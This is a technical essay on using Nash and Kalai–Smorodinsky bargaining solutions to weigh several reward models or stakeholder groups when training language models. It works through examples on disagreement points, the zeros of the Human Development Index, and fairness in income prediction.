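Foglia and colleagues report that their method outperformed several established optimizers on a small network that approximates the solution of a fluid-flow equation. The three losses in that test all measured the same kind of error in different regions of the fluid, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when losses have incompatible units.

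Small positive gains also make the weights hard to estimate, because a developer estimates average reward from a sample of responses and the weight 1/(V_i − d_i) magnifies the sampling error. If the true gain is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05 too low or too high, the weight comes out as 20 or 6.7 instead of 10. The same error hardly changes the weight of a party with a gain of 6. The errors in the weight don't cancel on average, since the mean of 20 and 6.7 is 13.3.

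More data helps, but small gains require much more of it. If a policy's rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and d is known exactly, estimating a gain of 1 with a standard error of 10% of the gain takes about 100 independent responses. Estimating a gain of 0.1 with the same relative error takes about 10,000. Early in training, when the policy is still close to the one that supplied d, all gains are small and the relative weights may be mostly noise.

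### Taking the zero from a policy

The arbitrary constant cancels if d is the average reward of an actual policy, measured with the same reward models on the same prompts. This holds even when the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

If V_i and d_i are measured on different prompts, the constant no longer cancels. For example, if a reward model adds 3 to every response to a coding prompt and subtracts 1 from every response to a medical prompt, V_i rises by 1 on an even mixture of the two. If the developer took d_i from an old test that contained only coding prompts, d_i rises by 3, so the party's measured gain falls by 2 even though its preferences have not changed.

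Wang and colleagues apply the same remedy to single responses. They point out that any non-linear function of a Bradley–Terry reward is sensitive to C(x), the constant for each prompt, so they subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt before transforming the result. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". A refusal would not work as a standard for helpfulness, so there they sample 64 responses per prompt from the model before reward training and use the estimated 85th percentile of their helpfulness rewards. Both references remove C(x), but most of the model's own responses fall below the helpfulness reference. Wang and colleagues leave the choice of reference to the developer.

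We still have to choose a policy, but this is easier to discuss than choosing a number on an unknown scale, because people can read the policy's responses and argue about whether it is a fair place to start. If the policy is available, there is also always an option that gives every party at least d. But if the policy is already Pareto-optimal, as B is, no party can gain over d without another falling below it.

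The choice still has a large effect on the result. Take three possible disagreement policies, each a mixture of A and C.

| Disagreement policy | d | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 20% A, 80% C | (2, 8) | (4, 8.67) |
| 50% A, 50% C | (5, 5) | (6.25, 7.5) |
| 80% A, 20% C | (8, 2) | (8.5, 3) |

Adding a constant to the rewards changes none of these results, but the second party's average reward ranges from 3 to 8.67 depending on the choice of d. The reference policy is an obvious candidate for d, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer it to the others.

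### The zeros of the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has faced the same question in its Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income into one number per country. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) define an index for each dimension as

(actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

The HDI's scale for life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years. Its scale for income runs from $100 to $75,000 per person a year, adjusted for prices, and uses the logarithm of income. The education score is the average of two indices, both with a minimum of zero years of schooling. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three scores, the cube root of their product. In 2023 Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806 per person. It scored 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income,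 which gave it an HDI of 0.515.

The minimum values are the disagreement point of this product, and UNDP describes them as natural zeros. The maximum for life expectancy only sets a unit. Raising it from 85 to 90 would multiply every health index by 65/70 and would not change the ranking, except for countries at the ceiling. Before 2010, when the HDI was the arithmetic mean of its three parts, the same change would have altered how much a year of life counted relative to a given rise in income. The geometric mean removed that problem but made the ranking depend on where the zeros are set.

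Moving the zero point can change rankings. An imaginary country with Benin's level of education, a life expectancy of 50 and an income of $15,000 has an HDI of 0.517, just ahead of Benin's 0.515. If the minimum income were $50 instead of $100, Benin would lead by 0.528 to 0.522. UNDP justifies the $100 minimum by pointing to subsistence production that official statistics miss in very poor economies. This supports a low minimum, but hardly that exact figure. For the minimum life expectancy of 20 years, UNDP cites historical evidence that no country fell below that level in the twentieth century.

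The 2010 version had a more extreme case, which the economist Martin Ravallion examined in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?* Zimbabwe had the lowest score, 0.14. Its income was barely above the minimum that UNDP used at the time, so its income index was close to zero and pulled down the whole product. Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to reach the next-lowest score, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's 0.24, through health alone, whereas through income alone it would have needed only $240 per person, still well below the Congo's income.

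The weights inside the product explain these numbers. A small gain has a large weight, so income counted for a great deal and life expectancy for very little. With Y for income, m for its minimum and L for life expectancy, the extra income that the HDI treats as equal to one more year of life is

Y × ln(Y/m) / (L − 20).

As Y approaches m, the logarithm approaches zero, and so does the value the index gives an extra year of life. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that this value was $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that shortened lives in Zimbabwe by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have raised the country's index.

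Ravallion found that the switch to the geometric mean, not the new bounds by themselves, caused the large fall in the value of longevity, though other bounds would have softened it. *Augmented Human Development* recounts that UNDP replaced the bounds in 2014, and the minimum income is now $100. For a country with an income of $180 and a life expectancy of 47, lowering the minimum from $170 to $100 raises the value of a year of life from $0.38 to $3.92. With the same $100 minimum and today's other bounds, the arithmetic mean would give about $18. A lower zero point fixes the extreme case, but the product still gives life in poor countries a lower value than the old formula did.

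UNDP made the change because the arithmetic mean let a high score in one dimension fully make up for a low one in another. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, agrees that Ravallion's proposed alternative has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly.

UNDP also uses a constant like ε in a companion index, which lowers a country's score for inequality. The index measures inequality in each dimension as 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean. Some adults have no schooling, and a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so UNDP adds one year to every adult's total. If half the adults in a country had no schooling and half had eight years, the measured inequality would be 0.40. Adding a tenth of a year instead would raise it to 0.78.

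## How does the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution differ?

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed their solution in 1975 as an alternative to Nash's. Like the HDI, it measures progress from a minimum towards a maximum. It requires every party to cover the same fraction of that distance, so the maximum affects the outcome, whereas the maximum values in the HDI only set units because UNDP multiplies the indices.

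### Equal fractions of the largest possible gain

The maximum here is the ideal point b, the combination of the best rewards that each party could get separately, with no party below its disagreement value. Usually no single policy achieves it. For two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-optimal outcome at which

(V_1 − d_1)/(b_1 − d_1) = (V_2 − d_2)/(b_2 − d_2).

On a graph, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from d to the ideal point b. In the running example, d = (0, 0). Policy A gives the first party its largest possible gain, 10, and policy C gives the second party its largest, also 10, so b = (10, 10). The line from d to b meets the edge between A and B, where V_2 = 20 − 2V_1, at (6.67, 6.67). Each party gets two thirds of its largest possible gain, and the policy uses B in five out of six conversations and A in the rest.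 The Nash solution, B, gives the first party 60% of its largest possible gain and the second party 80%.

The plain minimum rule also chose (6.67, 6.67), but only because both coordinates of the ideal point are 10. If we multiply the first reward by ten, the minimum rule moves to (9.68, 9.68), which is a different mixture of A and B. The ideal point becomes (100, 10), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes (66.7, 6.67), which is the same mixture as before. The mixture stays the same because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides each gain by the party's largest possible gain, which cancels the reward's unit.

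The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is scale invariant, but Garrido-Merchán (2026) wrongly describes it as "not scale invariant" in a summary table in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, and writes in the text that it gives up this invariance in exchange for monotonicity. The accompanying example divides a pie between a person whose utility is their share x and a risk-averse person whose utility is √(1 − x). The first person gets 0.618 of the pie under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 0.667 under Nash. Doubling the second person's utility also doubles their maximum utility, so each person's gain as a fraction of their maximum stays the same, and so does the split.

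Both solutions do depend on the shape of the utility functions. If the second person's utility were 1 − x, both would divide the pie equally. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, regard this dependence as a drawback in engineering, where people may take the logarithm of a measurement out of habit. In one of their test problems, taking the logarithm of one of the two objectives moved the solution, and they warn that a party could exploit this. They propose replacing each value with its rank among the candidate designs. Increasing transformations don't change the ranks, but the result then depends on how the candidates are sampled. A developer deciding whether to average raw rewards or probabilities of winning a comparison faces the same problem.

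### The 1975 theorem

For two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale and shift invariance, and individual monotonicity. The first three are Nash's conditions, and the last replaces his independence of irrelevant alternatives. Individual monotonicity means that if the feasible set grows while d and one party's best possible reward stay the same, the other party must not end up with less than before.

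The Nash solution can violate it. Suppose the developer finds a policy D with average rewards of (10, 7). The first party's best possible reward is still 10, and at every level of the first party's reward from 0 to 10, the most the second party can get is higher than before, except at C, where it is unchanged. The Nash solution moves from B to D, so the second party's reward falls from 8 to 7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (6.67, 6.67) to (7.69, 7.69), which is better for both parties.

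However, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a developer rules out every policy that gives the first party more than 6.67. The previous choice, (6.67, 6.67), is still available, but the ideal point is now (6.67, 10), so the solution moves to (5.45, 8.18). Removing options that the rule had not chosen therefore reduces the first party's gain from 6.67 to 5.45.

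The proof is shorter than Nash's. If we measure each reward from d and divide it by the party's largest possible gain, the ideal point becomes (1, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome becomes (s, s). In the example, s is 2/3. We then compare the full feasible set with a smaller one containing only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (s, s) and their mixtures. Swapping the parties leaves the smaller set unchanged, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality its solution is (s, s). The full set contains the smaller one and has the same ideal point, so by individual monotonicity each party must get at least s in the full set. Because (s, s) is Pareto-optimal in the full set, neither party can get more than s without the other getting less, so the solution must again be (s, s). Scale invariance lets us convert this result back to the original units. The argument assumes that parties may throw reward away, which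 makes (1, 0) and (0, 1) feasible without adding a Pareto-optimal outcome.

### When one party's best outcome improves

Suppose that A reaches 12 instead of 10 on the first reward and nothing else changes. Nash stays at B, while Kalai–Smorodinsky moves from (6.67, 6.67) to (7.38, 6.15). The second party loses about half a point, even though no policy has become worse for it. Individual monotonicity allows this because the first party's best possible reward has changed. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) therefore overstate the axiom in *Maximin Relative Improvement* when they say it guarantees every group at least as good a result from a richer class of models.

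If the improvement is real, there is a good case for the shift. The model may have learned to do something that only the first group needs, and under the Nash solution that group would get nothing from it. A party that could get 12 on its own also gives up more by accepting 6 than a party that could get 10 does.

However, the extra two points may come from a flaw in the reward model, as when the readability score favoured English text in Ichihara and colleagues' translation tests. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives a party more when its score is easier to inflate. The new policy uses A in three conversations out of thirteen. If the first party would really value the new A at only 5, the true average rewards are (5.77, 6.15), and both parties, even the one whose score was inflated, are worse off than under B or the old mixture.

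Nash resists this kind of inflation only up to a point.

| A's score on the first reward | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (6, 8) | (6.67, 6.67) |
| 12 | (6, 8) | (7.38, 6.15) |
| 20 | (10, 5.71) | (10.67, 5.33) |
| 30 | (15, 5) | (15, 5) |
| 100 | (50, 4.26) | (45.98, 4.60) |

When the score is above 12, the Nash solution no longer uses only B, and above 30, the Nash solution uses A more often than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. Neither rule can replace checking whether people like the high-scoring responses.

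### Three or more parties

With more than two parties, the line from d to b may not pass through any Pareto-optimal outcome. Suppose policy X gives three groups (10, 0, 10) and policy Y gives them (0, 10, 10). The ideal point is (10, 10, 10), but every mixture of X and Y gives the third group 10 and leaves at least one of the others with 5 or less. To equalise the fractions, the developer would have to make the model worse for the third group, which gives (5, 5, 5) at best. An even mixture of X and Y gives (5, 5, 10), which is better for the third group and no worse for the others.

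The usual extension gives up exact equality and maximises the smallest fraction,

min over i of (V_i − d_i)/(b_i − d_i).

For two parties with a convex feasible set, this gives the same answer as the line. With three, it can produce ties. If another policy gave (5, 5, 6), its smallest fraction would also be one half, and the rule could choose it even though (5, 5, 10) is better. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, avoid choosing the worse policy by considering only Pareto-optimal outcomes. Haruo Imai's 1983 repair, the lexicographic max-min (leximin) rule, goes further. Among the policies tied for the largest smallest fraction, it chooses those with the largest second-smallest fraction, and so on.

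The theorem doesn't extend to three parties. According to Han and colleagues, Roth proved in 1979 that no rule for more than two parties can meet all four conditions. Adding a third policy to the two above shows why. With only X and Y available, Pareto optimality gives the third group 10. Adding a policy with rewards (10, 10, 0) puts the three groups in symmetric positions, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require 6.67 for each. The third group loses 3.33, although the feasible set has only grown and everyone's best possible reward is still 10. Imai's weaker axiom protects a group from new options only if those options leave unchanged what the other groups can achieve among themselves. It doesn't apply here, because the first two groups could not both get 10 before. Imai also restores a limited independence of irrelevant alternatives, which covers only cases where d and the ideal point stay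 the same.

The max-min form still works when d is too high for the Nash solution to exist, as at d = (7, 9) in the running example. With (10, 10) as the ideal point, the smaller of the two fractions is largest at (5, 8.33), where it equals −2/3. Both parties miss their targets, but the rule still selects a Pareto-optimal policy.

Adding a duplicate reward model shifts the Nash solution but not the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because repeating a fraction can't change the minimum. For the same reason, a group of a million users counts no more than a group of ten. One unusual reward can determine the result if nearly every policy does badly on it. Binois and colleagues consider the solution suitable only when the objectives matter equally. Otherwise, they suggest setting limits on the more important ones.

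### Relative improvement in predicting incomes

Han and colleagues apply the solution to models that make predictions for several groups of people. A group's risk R_g(f) is the average loss of predictor f on that group. The disagreement point is the risk of a simple baseline f_0, such as predicting the average income for everyone. The ideal point comes from f_g*, the predictor from the same class with the lowest risk for group g alone. A group's relative improvement is

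ρ_g(f) = (R_g(f_0) − R_g(f)) / (R_g(f_0) − R_g(f_g*)),

and the method chooses the predictor with the largest smallest ρ_g.

They first prove that the problem is well behaved when the loss is convex and the class of models is convex and, in a suitable sense, closed and bounded. The achievable risks may still not form a convex set, but mixing predictors at random adds no Pareto-optimal outcomes, because averaging the parameters of two predictors gives one whose risk for each group is no higher than the average of theirs. Neural networks generally don't meet these convexity conditions. For language models, mixing policies at random makes the feasible set convex instead.

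For two groups, they prove that the line of equal relative improvement meets the Pareto-optimal outcomes exactly once, at the max-min solution. The first group does best at one end of the frontier and the second group does best at the other, so their relative improvements must be equal somewhere in between. They also prove that no group does worse than under the baseline, provided that the baseline belongs to the class of models. The baseline gives every group a relative improvement of zero, so the smallest relative improvement under the max-min solution can't be negative.

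The last main theorem bounds the loss in the smallest fraction when data are limited. The loss is at most a constant times the error in the estimated risks, divided by Δ, the maximum possible improvement of the group with the least room to improve. The error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so a group with a tenth as much room to improve can require a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee. Small possible gains cause the difficulty here, whereas small actual gains caused it for the Nash weights.

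Han and colleagues tested the method on income data for full-time workers from the 2018 American Community Survey. They divided workers by sex or by race in each of the 50 states and predicted the logarithm of income from age, education, marital status or whether the worker was the head of the household. In each of the resulting 400 cases, they fitted linear models with 10,001 weightings of the two groups and applied each rule to the resulting frontier. One group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's in 26% of the cases, and the two were within 25% of each other in only 27%.

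The main comparison is with minimax regret, which minimises the largest gap between a group's risk and its own lowest possible risk, without dividing by the possible improvement. The table shows three cases where the groups differ widely. Negative numbers mean the predictions were worse than the baseline's.

| Case | Possible improvement | Relative improvement under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
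| North Dakota, race, age | About 10 times larger for non-white workers | White −74%, non-white 82% |
| North Dakota, sex, education | About 3 times larger for women | Men −28%, women 58% |
| Hawaii, race, age | About 3.5 times larger for white workers | White 78%, non-white 24% |

Han and colleagues' method gave both groups 57% in the first case and equal percentages in the other two. That equality follows from the definition, so it isn't independent evidence that the method is fairer. The harm to white workers and to men in North Dakota is more informative, because the available baseline would have avoided it. The paper also plots the Nash solution, but its numerical comparisons are with minimax regret.

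The first case also shows a drawback of equal fractions. If one unit is the largest possible improvement for white workers, non-white workers could gain about ten. Under minimax regret, white workers lose 0.74 units and non-white workers gain 8.2. Under equal fractions, white workers gain 0.57 and non-white workers gain 5.7. Equal fractions therefore leave non-white workers about 2.5 units worse off than minimax regret does, and white workers 1.3 units better off. If an equal reduction in prediction error is worth the same to everyone, the loss outweighs the gain. Han and colleagues don't claim that their criterion is always best, and recommend it when the groups differ greatly in how predictable they are.

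### Comparing rules on loans and home visits

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) presents a framework that lets the user compare several rules before choosing one. The framework first predicts how likely each outcome of an action is. Each stakeholder's reward function scores every combination of action and outcome between 0 and 1, and the framework averages these scores over the predicted outcomes. It then applies Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, the plain minimum, the product of raw rewards and a rule that minimises the distance from the ideal point. It ranks these rules by measures the user selects, such as accuracy, profit or equal treatment of groups.

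In the first test, on data from the loan company Lending Club, the system could grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse. The stakeholders were a bank, the applicant and a regulator. The second test used an experiment on whether home visits raise infants' cognitive test scores, with a healthcare provider, a policymaker and a parent as stakeholders. In the lending test, systems designed only for prediction tended to be more accurate, but did worse on equal treatment and recommended a narrower range of actions. Better prediction models and more training data didn't clearly change how the compromise rules compared.

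Vineis and colleagues wrote the reward functions themselves and added random noise, so these tests don't show which bargaining rule real stakeholders would prefer. The tests also don't identify a general winner between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, perhaps partly because the system picks one action from a short list. In the running example without mixing, the smallest fractions for A, B and C are 0, 0.6 and 0, so both rules choose B.

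The final ranking also goes back to a weighted sum. The framework rescales each measure so that the worst rule in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds the measures using weights the user chooses. If two rules have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70, their rescaled scores are 1 and 0. Adding a third rule with an accuracy of 0.20 raises the second score to 0.83, which shrinks the gap between the first two rules from 1 to 0.17. Accuracy then does less to separate those two rules in the weighted sum, so adding a bad rule can change which of them ranks higher.

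### What the ideal point costs

With two or three possible actions, as in these tests, finding a stakeholder's best reward only requires looking at each action's score. Han and colleagues had to fit one extra linear model per group, which also takes little compute. For a language model, the ideal point normally requires a separate training run for each party, so three parties need three solo policies as well as the joint one. The joint run can then repeatedly raise the weight of the party with the smallest fraction, as Han and colleagues' method does for non-linear models. Training these policies is still much less work than mapping the whole set of Pareto-optimal outcomes, which becomes impractical as the number of parties grows.

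Each solo policy needs the same limit on KL divergence from the reference policy as the joint policy. Otherwise b_i depends on how far the developer was willing to push that one reward. A solo run that stops too early hurts its own party. If the first party's solo run reaches only 8 instead of 10, the ideal point becomes (8, 10) and the outcome changes from (6.67, 6.67) to (6.15, 7.69).

The solo runs should also keep the other parties at or above d. Han and colleagues omit this restriction, which can change the result. With d = (5, 0), the second party can get at most 8.33 without pushing the first below 5, and the solution is (7.73, 4.55). If we use the second party's unrestricted best of 10 instead, the solution is (7.5, 5).

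For a small KL limit K, with d set at the reference policy, the developer can estimate the ideal point without solo runs. Let s_i be the standard deviation of reward i among the reference policy's responses to a prompt. If the rewards are normally distributed with the same spread for every prompt, multiplying the probabilities by exp(r_i/γ) raises the average reward by s_i²/γ and produces a KL divergence of s_i²/(2γ²). Eliminating γ gives

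b_i − d_i = s_i √(2K),

ignoring the restriction that protects the other parties. For other distributions this is approximately true when K is small. The factor √(2K) is the same for every party, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then simply equalises gains measured in standard deviations.

The shortcut fails when a reward is close to its ceiling. If answers score 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, and the reference policy is right 90% of the time, s_i is 0.3. At K = 0.5 the formula gives a possible gain of 0.3, but the reward can rise by only 0.1. The developer would underestimate that party's fraction by a factor of three and give it too much weight in training.

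## Which outcome should serve as the disagreement point?

A developer needs to choose the disagreement point d before computing either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The table shows four candidates for d in the running example, using assumed average rewards for the reference policy and for a policy that always refuses to answer.

| Disagreement point | d | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
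|---|---|---|---|
| Each party's worst outcome | (0, 0) | (6, 8) | (6.67, 6.67) |
| Reference policy | (5, 0) | (7.5, 5) | (7.73, 4.55) |
| Policy that always refuses | (0, 9) | (1.5, 9.5) | (1.5, 9.5) |
| A randomly drawn party decides | (5, 5) | (6.25, 7.5) | (6.5, 7) |

The choice of d matters more here than the choice between the two solutions. Under Nash, the second party's reward ranges from 5 to 9.5 depending on d, whereas the two solutions differ by at most 1.33 in any row.

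### Each party's worst outcome

One option is to set d_i to the lowest average reward that any feasible policy gives party i. In the example, C is the worst policy for the first party and A is the worst for the second, so d = (0, 0). No policy can then produce a negative gain, and the status quo does not affect the result. Nakamura and Kaneko's origin is similar, but it must be a single state that is among the worst for everyone.

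A simpler version uses the bottom of a rating scale as the disagreement point. Vineis and colleagues do this when they multiply rewards scaled from 0 to 1. They say that this scaling loses no generality, which is true of a rule that subtracts the disagreement point d, as long as d is scaled too, but not of the raw product. Their Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky formulas contain separate disagreement values, which they treat as parameters. If those were all 0, the Nash rule would be the same as the raw product.

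This baseline favours a party whose worst outcome is mild. Suppose the model could also give the first group dangerous advice, and a policy that always did so had average rewards of (−20, 0). Nobody would choose that policy, but it moves d to (−20, 0) and both solutions to (5, 8.33). The first group now gets less because the model could do it serious harm, which seems backwards.

The worst outcome is also hard to measure. A learned reward usually has no lower limit, and the lowest score in a sample depends on the sample's size. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 10,000 lies about 3.9 below. Collecting more data therefore moves d even if the parties' preferences stay the same.

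### The reference policy

The reference policy is an actual model, so a developer can estimate d by sampling its responses. The strongest argument for using the reference policy is that nobody ends up worse off than before reward training. With d = (5, 0), the Nash solution gives the two parties gains of 2.5 and 5, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party about 55% of its largest possible gain.

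Using the reference policy as the disagreement point favors the party it already serves well. If the reference policy serves speakers of some language badly because its training data contained little of that language, their low disagreement value reduces their weight in the next round of training. They still gain, but they start and end at a lower level.

In their work on prediction, Han and colleagues recommend a baseline that is fixed before the bargaining starts, has a clear interpretation, and is not already a compromise between the groups. Predicting the average outcome for everyone meets these conditions. An existing model can also serve if it clearly represents the situation before the intervention. They advise against a model fitted to everyone's pooled data, because the room for improvement would then partly reflect earlier modelling choices, and a group satisfied with the existing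 compromise would have no incentive to bargain.

A language model's reference policy may fail the last condition. Developers usually train it on example answers before reward training begins, and whoever selects those answers has already balanced some groups' wishes against others'. Han and colleagues treat each baseline as defining a different bargaining problem, so they don't consider agreement between baselines a test of robustness. This doesn't help a developer choose a baseline, and a developer who is unsure which one is right would still benefit from knowing whether two defensible baselines lead to very different policies.

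A developer can protect every party from loss by requiring that each get at least its reference reward, while measuring gains from a point other than the reference policy. If the reference policy gives (7, 0), the Nash solution with that point as d is (8.5, 3). Measuring gains from (0, 0) and requiring only that the first party get at least 7 gives (7, 6). Both methods protect the first party, but using the reference policy as d also gives that party half of the available gain above 7.

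### A good enough answer

A third approach sets d at a standard of adequacy, so that a gain means doing better than "good enough". The developer can use the score of a fixed response, such as a polite refusal, or a quantile of the reference policy's scores. Rescaling or shifting the reward rescales or shifts the quantile in the same way, so the Nash solution remains scale and shift invariant. A quantile is also much more stable than a minimum, since the first percentile of a normal distribution lies 2.3 standard deviations below the mean no matter how many responses the developer samples.

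A fixed response can be adequate for one party and nearly ideal for another. Suppose the first reward measures helpfulness and the second harmlessness. Always refusing might score (0, 9), so harmlessness could gain at most 1. Both solutions then give (1.5, 9.5), which a model achieves by using B in a quarter of its conversations and C in the rest. If refusing scored 10 for harmlessness, no policy could give both parties a gain, and the Nash solution would not exist.

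Setting the disagreement point at a high quantile of the reference policy's rewards favours a party whose baseline is then close to the most it could get. Take a reference policy with average rewards of (0, 0) and normally distributed scores with standard deviations of 2 and 7. The 85th percentiles are about 2.1 and 7.3, and using them moves the Nash solution from B to (5.15, 8.28), in favour of the second party. With standard deviations of 6 and 8, the percentiles are 6.2 and 8.3, and no policy achieves both on average. This can happen because the responses that score this well for one party may not score as well for the other.

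Experiments with language models have used the 85th percentile, but that level has no special justification. A fixed response that people can read and judge is easier to defend than a percentile, provided that each party has room to improve on that response.

### A lottery for control

The developer could also use the average outcome of letting a randomly drawn party choose the policy. In the example, the first party would choose A and the second would choose C, so equal chances give d = (5, 5). The first party can get at most 7.5 if the second gets at least 5, and the second can get at most 8.33 if the first gets at least 5. The line from d to (7.5, 8.33) meets the edge between A and B at (6.5, 7), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party 60% of its largest possible gain. The Nash solution is (6.25, 7.5).

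This baseline treats the parties equally without comparing their units, and it does not depend on the model's history. It is also feasible, because the developer could run the lottery. A lottery between extreme policies is usually inefficient, so there is often another policy that makes everyone better off.

A party benefits when other parties' favourite policies also suit it. If C gave the first party some reward instead of none, that party's disagreement value would rise. A group with unusual needs lacks this advantage because it gets little whenever someone else wins the draw.

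The disagreement point d also depends on how many tickets each group gets. If the first group has two thirds of the users and therefore two thirds of the tickets, d becomes (6.67, 3.33) and the Nash solution becomes (7.5, 5). A designer who also gives that group an exponent of 2 counts its size twice, which moves the solution to (7.78, 4.44).

A more serious weakness is that a party can gain by making its favourite policy worse for others. Suppose the first party names a policy with average rewards of (10, −10) instead of A. It loses nothing if it wins the draw, but d falls from (5, 5) to (5, 0), and the Nash solution moves from (6.25, 7.5) to (7.5, 5). Breaking ties in the other party's favour would help only when the two policies are exactly equal for the party that chooses. The first party could name a policy at (9.9, −10) instead, which would give up almost nothing and gain nearly the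 same advantage. The problem can also arise by accident, because training on one reward alone does not protect the others.

### What happens without cooperation

Nash treated this kind of pressure as part of the bargaining. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), each party first commits to a threat, the strategy it will carry out if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point d, and the Nash solution determines the agreement from there. Each party therefore chooses its threat to influence the agreement, even though it hopes never to carry out the threat.

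The running example shows why a threat can work even if it would hurt the party that makes it. On the edge between A and B, the first party's reward under the Nash solution is

V_1 = (10 + d_1 − d_2/2)/2.

The first party should therefore accept a loss of one point at the disagreement point if doing so makes the second party lose more than two. For example, changing d from (5, 5) to (4, 0) raises the first party's reward in the agreement from 6.25 to 7 and lowers the second party's from 7.5 to 6. At an equilibrium of the threat game, neither party can improve its final reward by changing only its own threat.

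Letting threats set the disagreement point is a reasonable way to model a negotiation between two companies or two states, but as a fairness baseline it rewards the ability to do harm. A developer who simulated threats between user groups would give more to a group whose preferred policies could hurt the others, even though no user of a language model has made any such threat.

Foglia and colleagues use a milder form of non-cooperative play, in which no player tries to hurt another, to choose the disagreement point d for their optimizer, Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD. They divide a network's parameters into blocks and assign one block and one loss to each player. In the first phase, each player changes its own block to reduce its own loss, while the method corrects for the tendency of such games to cycle. The phase ends when the gradient of each player's loss with respect to its own block is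 small, which indicates an approximate Nash equilibrium but doesn't guarantee a stable one. The losses at the end of this phase become d.

In the second phase, the optimizer trains all the parameters together to maximise the softened product of gains described earlier, starting from the network that the first phase produced. It also pulls the parameters back towards that network, but less strongly as training continues.

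In the fluid-flow test, the three losses covered the left, centre and right of the fluid. The first phase took about 36 of the 500 training steps on average. The table gives the sum of the three test losses, averaged over ten runs, for each of three initial step sizes.

| Initial step size | Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.153 | 1.215 (PCGrad) |
| 0.001 | 1.293 | 1.873 (PCGrad) |
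| 0.0001 | 1.334 | 2.086 (MultiAdam) |

The method had the lowest sum of losses each time, but not the lowest value of every loss. At the largest step size, PCGrad had a loss of 0.118 on the right, against 0.155 for the new method. The sums at that step size differ by 0.062, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.08 between runs. The much larger differences at the smaller step sizes are hard to interpret, because the new method's first phase always used a step of 0.1 while the other methods had to start with the smaller steps. Some of the new method's advantage may come from having moved further.

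Foglia and colleagues also varied how close to equilibrium the first phase had to come before the switch, and the final losses were similar, with one run per setting. A second experiment trained one network to generate images of handwritten digits and a competing network to detect the generated images. Adding the bargaining phase produced better images, by a standard measure, than continuing with the first phase alone. Both experiments compare whole optimizers, so we can't tell from them how much the choice of d contributed.

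The method seems hard to transfer to user groups. In the fluid-flow test, each block of parameters belonged naturally to one region. A language model uses the same parameters for everybody, and giving one group the early layers and another the late ones would be arbitrary. Since the equilibrium depends on which group controls which parameters, d would be arbitrary too.

### What the axioms offer

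William Thomson's *Monotonicity of Bargaining Solutions with Respect to the Disagreement Point* (1987) examines the requirement that raising a party's disagreement value in d must not hurt that party. The Nash solution meets this requirement, as shown earlier, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution meets it for two parties.

The parties may have to bargain before they know d. Zvi Livne studied this case in the late 1980s, and Youngsub Chun and William Thomson (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, proposed that no party should lose by settling early. Suppose a developer will toss a coin to choose between the baselines (0, 0) and (9, 0). The Nash solutions are (6, 8) and (9.5, 1), so waiting gives the parties (7.75, 4.5) on average. Settling now, from the average baseline of (4.5, 0), gives (7.25, 5.5). Nash violates the condition because the first party does worse by settling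 now. Kalai–Smorodinsky also violates it in this example, giving the first party 7.60 now and an average of 8.08 later.

Rules that start at d and always move in the same direction until they reach the edge of the feasible set do pass. The average of the outcomes from two baselines is feasible and lies in that same direction from the average baseline, so the rule can go at least that far. One such rule gives every party the same absolute gain, but its result depends on the rewards' units. A developer can remove that dependence by dividing each gain by the difference between the party's best and worst feasible rewards, but the result then depends on the worst outcomes again, with the drawbacks described above.

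Hans Peters and Eric van Damme (1991), in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*, used a condition that the Nash solution does meet. If d moves part of the way along the straight line towards the chosen outcome, the chosen outcome must stay the same. The Nash solution meets this condition because such a move shrinks every party's gain at the solution by the same factor, so the relative weights 1/(V_i − d_i) don't change.

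Kalai–Smorodinsky can violate this condition, because a higher d reduces the most each party could get without pushing the other below its disagreement value. Moving d from (0, 0) halfway to the solution at (6.67, 6.67) changes the solution to (6.55, 6.90). This matters if a developer replaces the reference policy with a partly trained model and continues from there. Under Nash, the solution stays the same if the average rewards have moved in a straight line towards it. In real training they may not, and then the replacement can change the solution under either rule.

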